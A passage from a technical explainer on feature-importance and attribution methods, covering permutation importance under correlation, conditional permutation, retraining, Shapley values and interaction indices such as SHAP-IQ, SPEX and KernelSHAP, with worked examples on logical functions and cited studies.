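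With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the right order. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger weight. More data helped only partly. In a second simulation, which ranked features from least to most important, x₁ and x₂ had weights of 0.8 and should have had an average rank of 4. At high correlations their average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 examples. These results are all ranks, so they don't show how far off the scores were.

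A smaller example shows why the forests make these errors. Let the label be x₁ plus noise, and let x₂ be an irrelevant feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The data lie along the diagonal of a square, from the corner where both values are low to the corner where both are high. Shuffling x₂ creates points in the two empty corners, such as one with a high x₁ and a low x₂. A tree predicts the average label of the training examples in the same box as the new point. If that box extends into an empty corner, its examples come from near the diagonal, sometimes from the high end and sometimes from the low end. The forest's prediction in the corner therefore changes with x₂, so x₂ gets a positive score even though the label doesn't depend on it.

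Neural networks had a different problem. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them on data of this kind, predictions varied widely from one network to the next in the empty corners away from the diagonal. This variation increases the error after a shuffle, whether the predictions are too high or too low. A linear model uses the same formula in the corners as everywhere else, which in these simulations was also the true formula.

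*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature test and reproduced only part of the result. The forests again inflated the scores of x₁ and x₂, but the neural networks' scores stayed close to the formula's value of 0.167. The networks explained about 99% of the label's variance on new data, compared with 85% for the forests. The networks had probably learned the linear function closely enough to extend it into the empty corners. So a flexible model doesn't always inflate the scores.

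A linear model is not always safe either. Borgonovo and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to house prices in 506 districts of Boston. It predicted held-out prices better than their network or forest did. Yet shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220, while the total variance of the prices was only 84. When the replacement values were consistent with the other features, the error rose by 0.72. The forest was much less affected, presumably because its predictions are averages of training labels and so can't fall outside the range of those labels. On the same regression, SHAP gave the property-tax rate a score of $448,000 for a house with a predicted price of $6,000. The regression predicted prices of around minus $1 million for some of the artificial inputs used to compute that score.

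### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation avoids most of these impossible inputs by shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* does this in four steps:

1. Train a second model to predict the feature from all the others.
2. Subtract its predictions from the actual values to get residuals.
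3. Shuffle the residuals among the examples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Put the resulting column into the original model and measure the rise in error.

In a linear model with weight β, the score becomes 2β² times the variance of the residuals. In the ten-feature test, the correct score of x₁ therefore falls from 0.167 to about 0.033 as its correlation with x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9. Borgonovo and colleagues' linear models and networks gave scores close to 0.033, while their forests' scores varied more.

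The fivefold drop would occur even with a perfect model, because conditional permutation measures only what x₁ adds to the other features. A large gap between the two kinds of score is therefore not, by itself, evidence of extrapolation. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for biased permutation scores, treats such a gap in its simulations as a sign of inflation, but some of that gap must exist because the two scores measure different things. Hooker and colleagues separate the two effects by counting as bias only the difference between the fitted model's score and the true function's score.

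Conditional permutation has a clearer advantage in testing whether a feature matters at all. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* shows that ordinary shuffling can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score however large the test set, even in a linear model. The model's weights are never exactly right, and the small errors in the weights of correlated features don't average out. In the paper's 2023 simulations, with 300 examples and 100 features, significance tests based on ordinary shuffling of a neural network's inputs produced more false positives than the intended 5% as correlation rose. Tests based on conditional permutation stayed at the intended rate. Both methods ranked the features about equally well.

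Burk and colleagues' 2026 example shows the same problem. The corrected 95% interval for x₂ in their boosted model was entirely above zero, from 0.0005 to 0.0017, although x₂ has no effect on the label. The model probably does use x₂ slightly. If so, the interval correctly describes the model but could mislead readers into thinking that x₂ affects the label.

The method requires an extra model for every feature, and the scores depend on how good that model is. Shuffling residuals also assumes that their spread doesn't depend on the other features' values. Borgonovo and colleagues found that the shuffled values could still fall outside the feature's range. They fixed this by converting each feature to a normal distribution by rank, shuffling the residuals on that scale and converting back. They proved that this reproduces the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal.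 The choice of conditional method can matter a great deal. On the Boston data, this method produced the 0.72 for zoning, while another, which used synthetic copies called knockoffs, left the score at 54.

### Dropping a feature and retraining

Retraining without the feature creates no artificial inputs, but it requires one training run per feature, or several if training is random. It also makes two perfectly correlated features both look unimportant, however useful they are, as Covert and colleagues point out.

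According to Hooker and colleagues' analysis, the retraining score for a linear model with squared error is half the conditional permutation score. Retraining loses the part of the feature that the other features can't predict, while conditional permutation replaces that part with an unrelated one of the same size. Burk and colleagues ran all three methods with random forests on their four-feature data. The table compares their results with the formulas' values for the true function.

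| Feature | Shuffling: formula | Shuffling: forest | Conditional: formula | Conditional: forest | Retraining: formula | Retraining: forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 8 | 6.67 | 2.88 | 3.06 | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.002 |
| x₃ | 2 | 1.82 | 2 | 1.87 | 1 | 0.50 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.004 |

x₁ scores about four times as high as x₃ under ordinary shuffling, and about one and a half times as high under the other two methods. Each ratio is reasonably close to the one given by that method's formula. The first ratio is useful for predicting what happens if the x₁ column gets scrambled in a running system, and the second for deciding whether to keep collecting x₁. The retraining scores are about half the expected size and lie outside their printed confidence intervals, probably because the software reports a median change in error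 instead of a mean.

The score of 0.15 for x₂ under ordinary shuffling is clearly wrong as a description of the data, but it is only about 2% of the score for x₁. Retraining produced a different error by giving x₄, which is pure noise, a tiny score with a p-value below 10⁻³². A likely reason is that a forest considers only a random subset of features at each split, and the default subset size falls from two to one when the number of features falls from four to three. The retrained forest is then slightly worse whichever feature is removed.

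Shuffling a feature's column and retraining on the shuffled data keeps the number of features constant. Hooker and colleagues tried this on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining, probably because the dataset also contains a "feels-like" temperature. When they added noise features that were correlated with the real ones, however, significance tests based on this method often had false positive rates far above 5%. Drawing the replacement values conditional on the other features before retraining brought the rate back to about 5%. Hooker and colleagues regard this combination as close to a gold standard, but it needs a model of each feature and a new training run.

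### Shuffling correlated features together

Conditional permutation and retraining both give low scores to features that duplicate each other. Shuffling a whole group in the same order, so that each row receives all its values for the group from one other row, measures what the group contributes together. For two additive terms, the group's score is

2 Var f₁ + 2 Var f₂ + 4 Cov(f₁, f₂)

When the terms are independent, the joint score is the sum of the two separate scores, as *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data* (2014) confirmed in simulations. Positive covariance between the terms makes the joint score larger. In the ten-feature test at a correlation of 0.9, x₁ and x₂ score 0.167 each but about 0.63 together. If their weights had opposite signs, the joint score would be about 0.04, because the two terms would mostly cancel. The separate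 scores would be the same in both cases, so the joint score can't be calculated from them.

Group scores are also less sensitive to how a model divides its weight among nearly identical features. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) reports an experiment with additive models in which the label depended on only one of two features. As the correlation between the features rose to 1, the group's importance stayed constant, while each feature's individual score ended up at half the total.

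A group score can't show which features in the group matter, and shuffling the group still breaks any correlation with features outside it. Subject knowledge may be enough to choose the groups, for example when several columns come from the same blood test. Otherwise the groups have to come from a clustering algorithm, and *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) warns that the choice of algorithm and settings critically affects the results and has no obvious solution.

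## Removing features singly or in every combination

Leave-one-out and add-one-in test features one at a time, while the Shapley value uses every combination. All three can disagree, even on functions of two independent bits, where neither correlation nor extrapolation can be the cause.

### Four functions at one input

The sum x₁ + x₂ and the logical functions AND, OR and XOR are all symmetric. At the input (1, 1), with 0 as the reference value for a removed feature, x₁ and x₂ therefore get the same score within each function.

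| Function | v, none kept | v, one kept | v, both kept | Leave-one-out | Add-one-in | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With two features, each is added first in one order and last in the other. Adding it first gives its add-one-in score and adding it last gives its leave-one-out score, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two. These scores differ whenever the features interact, so all three methods agree only when the function is additive, as the courier function was.

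Leave-one-out gives each input of AND the whole output, because removing either one loses it, so the two scores add up to twice the output. For OR the scores add up to 0, because either input alone is enough to keep the output. Add-one-in makes the opposite errors. For XOR, removing one input raises the output from 0 to 1, and so does restoring one input when both are missing. Leave-one-out therefore gives each input a score of −1 and add-one-in gives it 1. These average to a Shapley value of 0, the same score as a feature that the function ignores.

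With more than two features, the Shapley value is no longer the mean of the leave-one-out and add-one-in scores. Suppose all three members of a committee vote for a proposal that needs two votes to pass. Removing one vote still leaves two, so leave-one-out gives each member 0. One vote alone is not enough, so add-one-in also gives each member 0. The Shapley value is 1/3, because the second member to arrive always decides the vote and each member is equally likely to be second. With d features, add-one-in covers only the 1/d of orders in which a feature comes first, and leave-one-out covers the 1/d in which it comes last. For 20 features, the two scores together cover a tenth of the orders in the Shapley average.

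### The same functions with random bits

Replacing removed features with fair random bits changes every Shapley value in the table.

| Function | v, none kept | v, one kept | v, both kept | Leave-one-out | Add-one-in | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 3/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| OR | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
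| XOR | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/4 |

Because the bits are independent and evenly distributed, marginal and conditional replacement would give the same numbers.

At (1, 1), each input of AND now scores three times as much as each input of OR, although both functions output 1. Shapley values divide the difference between the output and its average over random inputs. AND outputs 1 for a quarter of input pairs, so its two inputs share a difference of 3/4 and score 3/8 each. OR outputs 1 for three quarters of input pairs, so its inputs share 1/4 and score 1/8 each. At (0, 0), each input scores −3/8 for OR and −1/8 for AND.

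This affects rankings within a single model too. If a model computes (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₃ OR x₄) and all four inputs are 1, a zero reference gives all four features a score of 1/2. With random bits as the reference, the first two features appear three times as important as the others. Both rankings are valid, but the first reflects the change from an input of all zeros, while the second reflects how unusual the output is.

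### Permutation importance for a perfect classifier

Suppose a classifier computes one of the logical functions perfectly on a dataset of independent fair bits. Its error starts at zero, and shuffling x₁ changes that bit in half of the examples.

For AND, the change causes an error only if x₂ is 1, which happens half the time, so the score is 1/4. For OR, it causes an error only if x₂ is 0, so the score is again 1/4. For XOR, every change causes an error, so the score is 1/2. XOR therefore has the highest permutation importance of the three, although its Shapley values at (1, 1) were zero or negative. Errors can't cancel, because every wrong prediction raises the score, whether the output went up or down.

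With k inputs, shuffling one input of OR can change the output only when the other k − 1 are all 0. The score is therefore ½ × 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ = 1/2ᵏ, and it is the same for AND. For ten inputs, this is about one error in a thousand examples, even though the classifier uses all ten. The low score is an accurate measure of error, since always answering 1 for OR would also be right 1,023 times out of 1,024, but it is little help in understanding how the classifier works. For a k-input XOR, the score is 1/2 for any k.

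### Joint terms and how each method divides them

Writing the logical functions as polynomials explains these scores:

- x₁ AND x₂ = x₁x₂
- x₁ OR x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂
- x₁ XOR x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The products are the interactions. Game theorists call the general version of these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a set S is the part of v(S) that the dividends of its smaller subsets don't explain:

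m(S) = Σ (−1)^(s − l) v(L)

The sum runs over every subset L of S, and s and l are the sizes of S and L. For a pair, the dividend is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). The dividends of all subsets of S, including the empty set, add up to v(S). When every feature is 1 and the reference is 0, the dividends are the coefficients of the polynomial.

The three methods differ only in how they allocate joint terms. Add-one-in leaves them out and gives each feature only its own term. Leave-one-out gives every feature in a joint term the full amount. The Shapley value divides each joint term equally:

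φᵢ = Σ m(S) / s

The sum is over every set S that contains feature i. Each joint term is divided equally among its features because it appears only when the last of them is added, and each is equally likely to be last. For OR, each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For XOR, each gets 1 − 2/2 = 0 because its share of the interaction cancels its own effect.

Dividends depend on the replacement rule. With random bits, each feature's individual term is 1/4 for both AND and OR, but the joint term is 1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR. Each feature gets half of the joint term, which gives the table's totals of 3/8 for AND and 1/8 for OR. For XOR, the individual terms are zero under this rule, and the joint term of −1/2 gives each feature −1/4.

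The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value from the study of voting, divides the terms differently, giving all subsets equal weight. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) show in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that it gives each feature 1/2ˢ⁻¹ of a joint term of size s. It therefore divides pairs as the Shapley value does, and the scores for XOR still cancel. For a three-way AND, each feature gets 1/4, so the scores add up to only 3/4 of the output.

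### What single scores lose

A function of d features has up to 2ᵈ − 1 dividends besides the constant, and attribution reduces them to d scores. With 20 features, 20 scores can summarize more than a million dividends, so very different functions can have the same scores. With a zero reference, for example, x₁ and x₂ each score 1/2 under AND, OR and their average. Removing one feature lowers the output by 1 for AND, by 0 for OR and by 1/2 for the average, so a reader can't infer the effect of removing a feature from its score.

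*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), using features with an average of zero. Every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both models. But in the second model, a small increase in x₂ has twice as much effect as in the first, and setting x₂ to zero also removes the effect of x₃.

Their example of cancellation is an admissions rule, f = g + d − 2dg, which admits an applicant if f is above zero. Gender g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and department d is 1 or −1. A woman who applies to department 1 has f = 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there has f = 2 and is admitted. If both variables average zero and are independent, the Shapley values for the woman's rejection are 0 for both gender and department. An auditor with only these scores would conclude that gender had no effect.

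Kumar and colleagues found a milder case in a decision tree that predicted whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. At 10 o'clock with a light reading of 320, the predicted probability was 0.01. Adding the light reading first raised the expected prediction by 0.16, but adding it after the hour lowered the expected prediction by 0.24. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.04, which makes the light reading look like a minor feature.

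Shapley values divide a total fairly, as their definition requires. This makes them useful for sharing out credit, but not for predicting the effect of changing one feature, which depends on the joint terms. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, also argue that combining interactions into one score per input loses important information, and they add scores for pairs of inputs.

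### Scores for pairs and larger groups

The simplest remedy is to report the joint terms too. For features i and j, and a set T of other features that are already present, the interaction is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is how much the presence of j changes the effect of adding i. In the zero-reference example, T is empty and the interaction is 0 for the sum, 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. This one extra number distinguishes all four functions. A positive interaction usually indicates complementary features and a negative one redundant features, but XOR's interaction is negative because the second feature reverses the effect of the first rather than duplicating it.

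With more than two features, the interaction between a pair depends on the set T of other features present, so an interaction index has to average over the possible sets. The Shapley interaction index averages as if the pair were a single player arriving in a random order, but its scores don't add up to the change in output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed an index whose scores do add up in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. Their index of order k scores sets of up to k features and assigns interactions among more than k features to sets of exactly k. The scores in *Faith-Shap* (2022) also add up to the change in output, but they are chosen to match v(S), the output with only the features in S present, as closely as possible across all subsets, with subsets weighted by size.

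The three indices give different scores even for a simple function, such as a three-way AND evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a zero reference. The function's only joint term involves all three features. When scores are allowed only for single features and pairs, each index has to assign that term to these smaller sets, even though it belongs to none of them.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total of all six scores |
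| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The output rises by 1, so the Shapley interaction index overstates the total. Shapley-Taylor correctly gives single features 0, but its scores predict an output of 1/3 when two features are present, and the true output is 0. Faith-Shap's scores predict 1/6 when two features are present and −1/6 when one is. Its total squared error is half that of Shapley-Taylor, but it gives negative scores to single features that can only raise the output. If triples are allowed, both methods give the triple 1 and everything else 0.

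To avoid evaluating v for every subset, Dhamdhere and colleagues first chose the features with high individual scores and then looked for interactions among them. The first step can discard the features with the strongest interactions, because individual scores, such as the Shapley values for XOR, can cancel to zero.

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) proposed a general estimator, SHAP-IQ, in the paper of the same name. It works for any interaction index that satisfies three conditions:

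- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: relabelling the features doesn't change the scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never interacts gets only its own effect, and every larger set that contains it gets zero.

Each index can be written as a weighted sum of v over all subsets of features. The weight depends only on the subset's size and how many of the interacting features it contains. One model call can therefore update the estimate for every interaction at once, whereas earlier methods based on random feature orders needed many calls for each full update.

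In their 2023 experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues explained a sentiment classifier's predictions for 14-word film reviews with up to 16,384 calls each. Because 14 words have 16,384 subsets, they could also compute exact values to check the estimates. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling random orders for the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices. For Faith-Shap, an existing regression method did better on the sentiment classifier, while SHAP-IQ did better on synthetic functions of 30 features. In one review, "not" and "bad" had a strongly positive interaction, as they should in a phrase like "not bad". SHAP-IQ still has to keep an estimate for each interaction, and 100 features form 161,700 triples.

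### AND terms and OR terms

Dividends use only AND terms, which makes OR look more complicated than it is. A description that also allows OR terms needs just one term for x₁ OR x₂, instead of three AND terms. XOR becomes one OR term minus one AND term. Zheng and colleagues use both kinds by splitting v into two parts, calculating AND terms from one and OR terms from the other. They choose the split that minimizes the total size of the terms. In their example "raining cats and dogs", masking any of the four words removes an AND term for "heavy rain". In "boring and disappointing", an OR term for negative sentiment disappears only when both adjectives are masked.

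This method assumes that the simplest description is the right one. Any split reproduces v exactly, so we can't tell from the model's outputs alone which split is right. Calculating all the terms also requires v for every subset, so the method can handle only a few words or image regions at a time.

Zheng and colleagues' main result explains why a group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. They give a group its proportional share of every term that includes the whole group, so two features in a five-way term get 2/5 of it. Terms that include only some of the group's members count towards the individual scores but not the group's. Two features that together add 2 to the output without interacting therefore get a group score of 0. The score measures how far the features act as a unit, so it is a poor guide to what the group contributes.

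A group's score also depends on whether the method describes the function with AND terms or OR terms. If the function is the OR of two features, a single OR term gives the pair a score of 1, while the equivalent AND terms give it −1. Anyone using these scores needs to know which terms the method uses.

### Measuring the loss and grouping features

Kumar and colleagues measure how much each Shapley value leaves out, rather than listing interactions. They take a feature's contribution at every subset and find the closest approximation that comes from a single function on the subsets. The change in that function from the empty set to the full set is the Shapley value, and the part the approximation misses is the Shapley residual. All the residuals are zero if and only if v is additive. For two features, the length of each residual is half the size of the interaction.

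In the office example, the light reading had a near-zero score but a large residual, which showed that the score was an average of opposing effects. The method makes no assumption about which interactions exist, but it requires computing v for every subset of features, and Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features. They also left open whether seeing residuals helps people make better decisions.

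*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) keeps interacting features together instead of dividing their joint terms between them. The method assumes that the function is a sum of terms, each depending on its own block of features. It finds these blocks and scores each one by how much the output changes when only that block is present. For x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the score is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂ and x₃ together. Sivill and Flach proved that these scores equal the Shapley values when each block is treated as one player. With conditional replacement, correlated features can also end up in the same block even if they don't interact in the function.

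| Function at (1, 1), zero reference | Shapley values | Pair interaction | Shapley Sets | Residual length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 and 1, separately | 0 |
| AND | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 for the pair | 1/2 |
| OR | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 | 1 for the pair | 1/2 |
| XOR | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 for the pair | 1 |

Shapley Sets and the length of the residual both show that the features interact, but neither distinguishes AND from OR. A reader who sees x₁ and x₂ grouped at least knows not to interpret them separately.

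Shapley Sets takes far fewer steps than methods that need every subset, because its number of steps grows as d log d, where d is the number of features. It tests one feature against a whole block of others and looks inside the block only if it detects an interaction. This test can miss interactions that oppose each other. In x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, with all features at 1 and a zero reference, the two joint terms cancel when testing x₁ against x₂ and x₃ together, so the test detects no interaction. The method draws its test inputs at random from the data, and another draw might reveal the interaction. Chains of interactions cause a different problem. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, all four features belong to the same block, and the only score is the total change in output.

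### Finding a few strong interactions in long texts

A language model's input may contain hundreds of words. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) explains that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of features. Among 100 words there are about 75 million sets of five. The SPEX method, introduced by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few words. Their opening example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

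SPEX describes v with parity terms. A parity term for a set of words switches between 1 and −1 each time someone masks or restores one of them. XOR needs only a constant and one parity term, while AND and OR each need a constant and three. According to a conversion table in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a Shapley value includes only parity terms for odd numbers of words. A parity term for an even number of words therefore adds nothing to any word's Shapley value, however large its coefficient, which explains the cancellation in XOR.

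The search in SPEX works as follows:

1. Run the model on batches of masked inputs, chosen so that each batch yields sums of many parity coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
2. Repeat each batch with certain words switched between masked and kept. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words.
3. Read the pattern of signs as an encoded message that identifies the set. The masks follow an error-correcting code, so the answer can survive some noise in the model's outputs.
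4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and look for more in the sums that remain.

For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, this method takes about 20,000 model calls. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features would need about one and a half times as many. But if there are many large coefficients, they overlap in the sums and the method can fail.

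Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Across the dataset, SPEX matched the annotations better than Faith-Shap did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations only list sentences, without indicating how they combine. The scoring rule has the same limitation because it gives each interaction the fraction of its sentences that annotators marked, so one marked sentence scores as well as all three together. High scores therefore show that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but are weaker evidence that it identifies how they combine.

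In another test, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. It wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation, but on its own it shows only that the four words jointly made the correct answer less likely.

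ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for equally accurate predictions, because it also assumes that large interactions come with large terms for their subsets. Butler and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 samples from sentiment and image-captioning tasks. When they dropped one feature from the set for one of the largest terms, the smaller set's term was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs, and reads the parity terms from the trees.

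AND and OR satisfy the extra assumption because their single-feature parity terms are as large as the joint one, but XOR violates it completely. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, and splitting on either XOR input alone gives no improvement, so nothing favors making the first split. Butler and colleagues' simulations confirmed that boosted trees do worse on functions of this kind. The method therefore needs fewer calls to find the interactions that appear common in language models, but it may miss those that show up least in single-feature scores.

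On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model without interactions. These masks keep each feature with a probability of one half. For a 256-word review, nearly all of them leave between 104 and 152 words, so the test is weak evidence of how the model behaves when only a few words are missing. In a second test, closer to ordinary use, Butler and colleagues removed the features that each method ranked as most influential from the full input and measured how much the output changed. The features ProxySPEX identified were more influential than the linear model's on all four datasets. Those SPEX identified were more influential than the linear model's only on the sentiment task, because SPEX had too few masks on the others.

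*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also trains boosted trees on masked inputs. Its method, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction indices directly from the trees' leaves, which is much faster than extracting parity terms from deep trees. It can then estimate the interactions in whatever the trees failed to predict and add them as a correction. Without the correction, the estimated interaction is zero for any features that never appear on the same path through a tree.

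The correction introduces noise that grows quickly with the size of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model calls is much larger than dᵏ⁻¹ for interactions of up to k features. For triples among 100 words, that means far more than 10,000 calls. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method, with both small and large numbers of calls. Many of the tabular tests used boosted trees to explain boosted trees, which could favour the method, but it kept its advantage on neural networks. Where exact values were available, the error was the distance from a chosen index, so a low error doesn't show which index to use.

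## Estimating Shapley values and testing the estimator on additive models

In general, computing an exact Shapley value requires v(S) for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, because a feature's effect may depend on any combination of the others. With 30 features, there are about a billion subsets. At a millisecond per model call, explaining one prediction would take about 12 days with a fixed reference, and more than three years with 100 background rows (the rows that supply replacement values). Estimators reduce the computation by sampling subsets, and exact shortcuts reduce it by using the form of the model.

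### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator follows the definition directly:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with every feature removed, restore them in that order, and record v after each one.
3. Credit each feature with the change that followed its return.
4. Repeat with new orders and average.

Each order takes d + 1 evaluations of v and gives one change in v per feature. These changes sum to v(D) − v(∅), so the features' average changes do too. The estimate is unbiased, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

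If v is additive, every order gives the same changes, so one order is enough. For AND at (1, 1) with a zero reference, each order gives one feature a change of 1 and the other a change of 0, so after 100 orders the standard error of each feature's estimated score is 0.05. For XOR, the true score of each feature is 0, but the changes are 1 and −1, which doubles the standard error to 0.1.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method draws separate orders for each feature. This takes almost twice as many evaluations, but it allows an adaptive variant that uses more of them for features whose changes vary most. In a 2022 comparison on boosted trees, Chen and colleagues found that adaptive methods converged fastest on a dataset with 280 features, while a version of KernelSHAP did best on datasets with 10 and 79. They suspected this was because many of the 280 features hardly mattered. To check, they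 added 100 unused features to the ten-feature dataset, which slowed every method, but the adaptive ones least.

Pairing each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. The joint term of a two-way interaction goes to whichever feature comes last, so averaging over an order and its reverse gives each feature exactly half. Pairing is not exact for larger interactions. For a three-way AND, one order and its reverse give average scores of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each.

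### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP fits an additive function u(S) to v(S), where u(S) is a constant β₀ plus a coefficient βᵢ for each feature in S. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ W(S) [v(S) − u(S)]², with W(S) = (d − 1) / [n(s) × s × (d − s)]

Here s is the size of S and n(s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so KernelSHAP constrains β₀ to equal v(∅) and the other coefficients to add up to v(D) − v(∅). If the sum covers every subset, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even when v is far from additive. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) traces this theorem to Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

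In practice, KernelSHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to W and fits only those. The weights favour very small and very large subsets. With 20 features, there are more than a million subsets, but about 30% of the draws go to the 40 that keep only one feature or remove only one.

The constraints leave d − 1 unknown coefficients, so d − 1 subsets are enough to determine them if their equations are linearly independent. Whether the result is correct depends on v. At (1, 1, 1) with a zero reference, the additive function ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃ and the non-additive function x₁x₂ + x₃ both have Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 1.

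| Subsets drawn, besides none and all | Scores for ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃ | Scores for x₁x₂ + x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1} and {2} | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| {1} and {3} | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 3} | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| {1}, {2, 3}, {2} and {1, 3} | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| all six | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |

Any full-rank set gives the right answer for the additive function. With the other function, the first three draws each give different scores, and the third gives a score of zero to x₃, the most important feature. The quality of the fit can't be used to detect this problem, because two equations in two unknowns always fit perfectly.

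The fourth draw succeeds because it consists of complementary pairs. Keeping only x₁ gives v = 0, which implies β₁ = 0. Keeping only x₂ and x₃ gives v = 1, which implies β₁ = 1 because the coefficients must add up to 2. The regression averages these two values, giving β₁ = 1/2.

Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing works in general. They split v into an odd part, [v(S) − v(D∖S)]/2, which changes sign when S is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and regression on complementary pairs fits the two parts separately. Fumagalli and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Mayer and Wüthrich that paired KernelSHAP is exact if no interaction involves more than two features. With a three-way AND, the two pairs in the table give 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

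### Exact shortcuts for linear models and trees

Shapley values for a linear model can be computed without sampling under marginal replacement or a fixed reference, because each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean or reference value. A version of this calculation for conditional replacement also assumes that the data are jointly normal, which Chen and colleagues say is rare in practice.

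For decision trees, Interventional TreeSHAP gives exact scores under marginal replacement or a fixed reference. It compares the input with one background row at a time and works through the leaves. Suppose reaching a leaf requires the input's values for *a* features and the background row's values for *b* others. The leaf contributes its value to v(S) only if S contains all of the first group and none of the second. Each feature in the first group therefore gets (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)! times the leaf's value, and each in the second gets minus *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)! times it. For example, a leaf that requires two of the input's values and none of the background row's is an AND, and each of the two features gets half the leaf's value.

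The scores for a whole forest are sums over leaves, background rows and trees, so computing time grows only linearly with the number of each. The method requires the model's output to be a sum over trees. In a boosted classifier, the trees usually sum to the log-odds, so the scores explain the log-odds rather than the probability.

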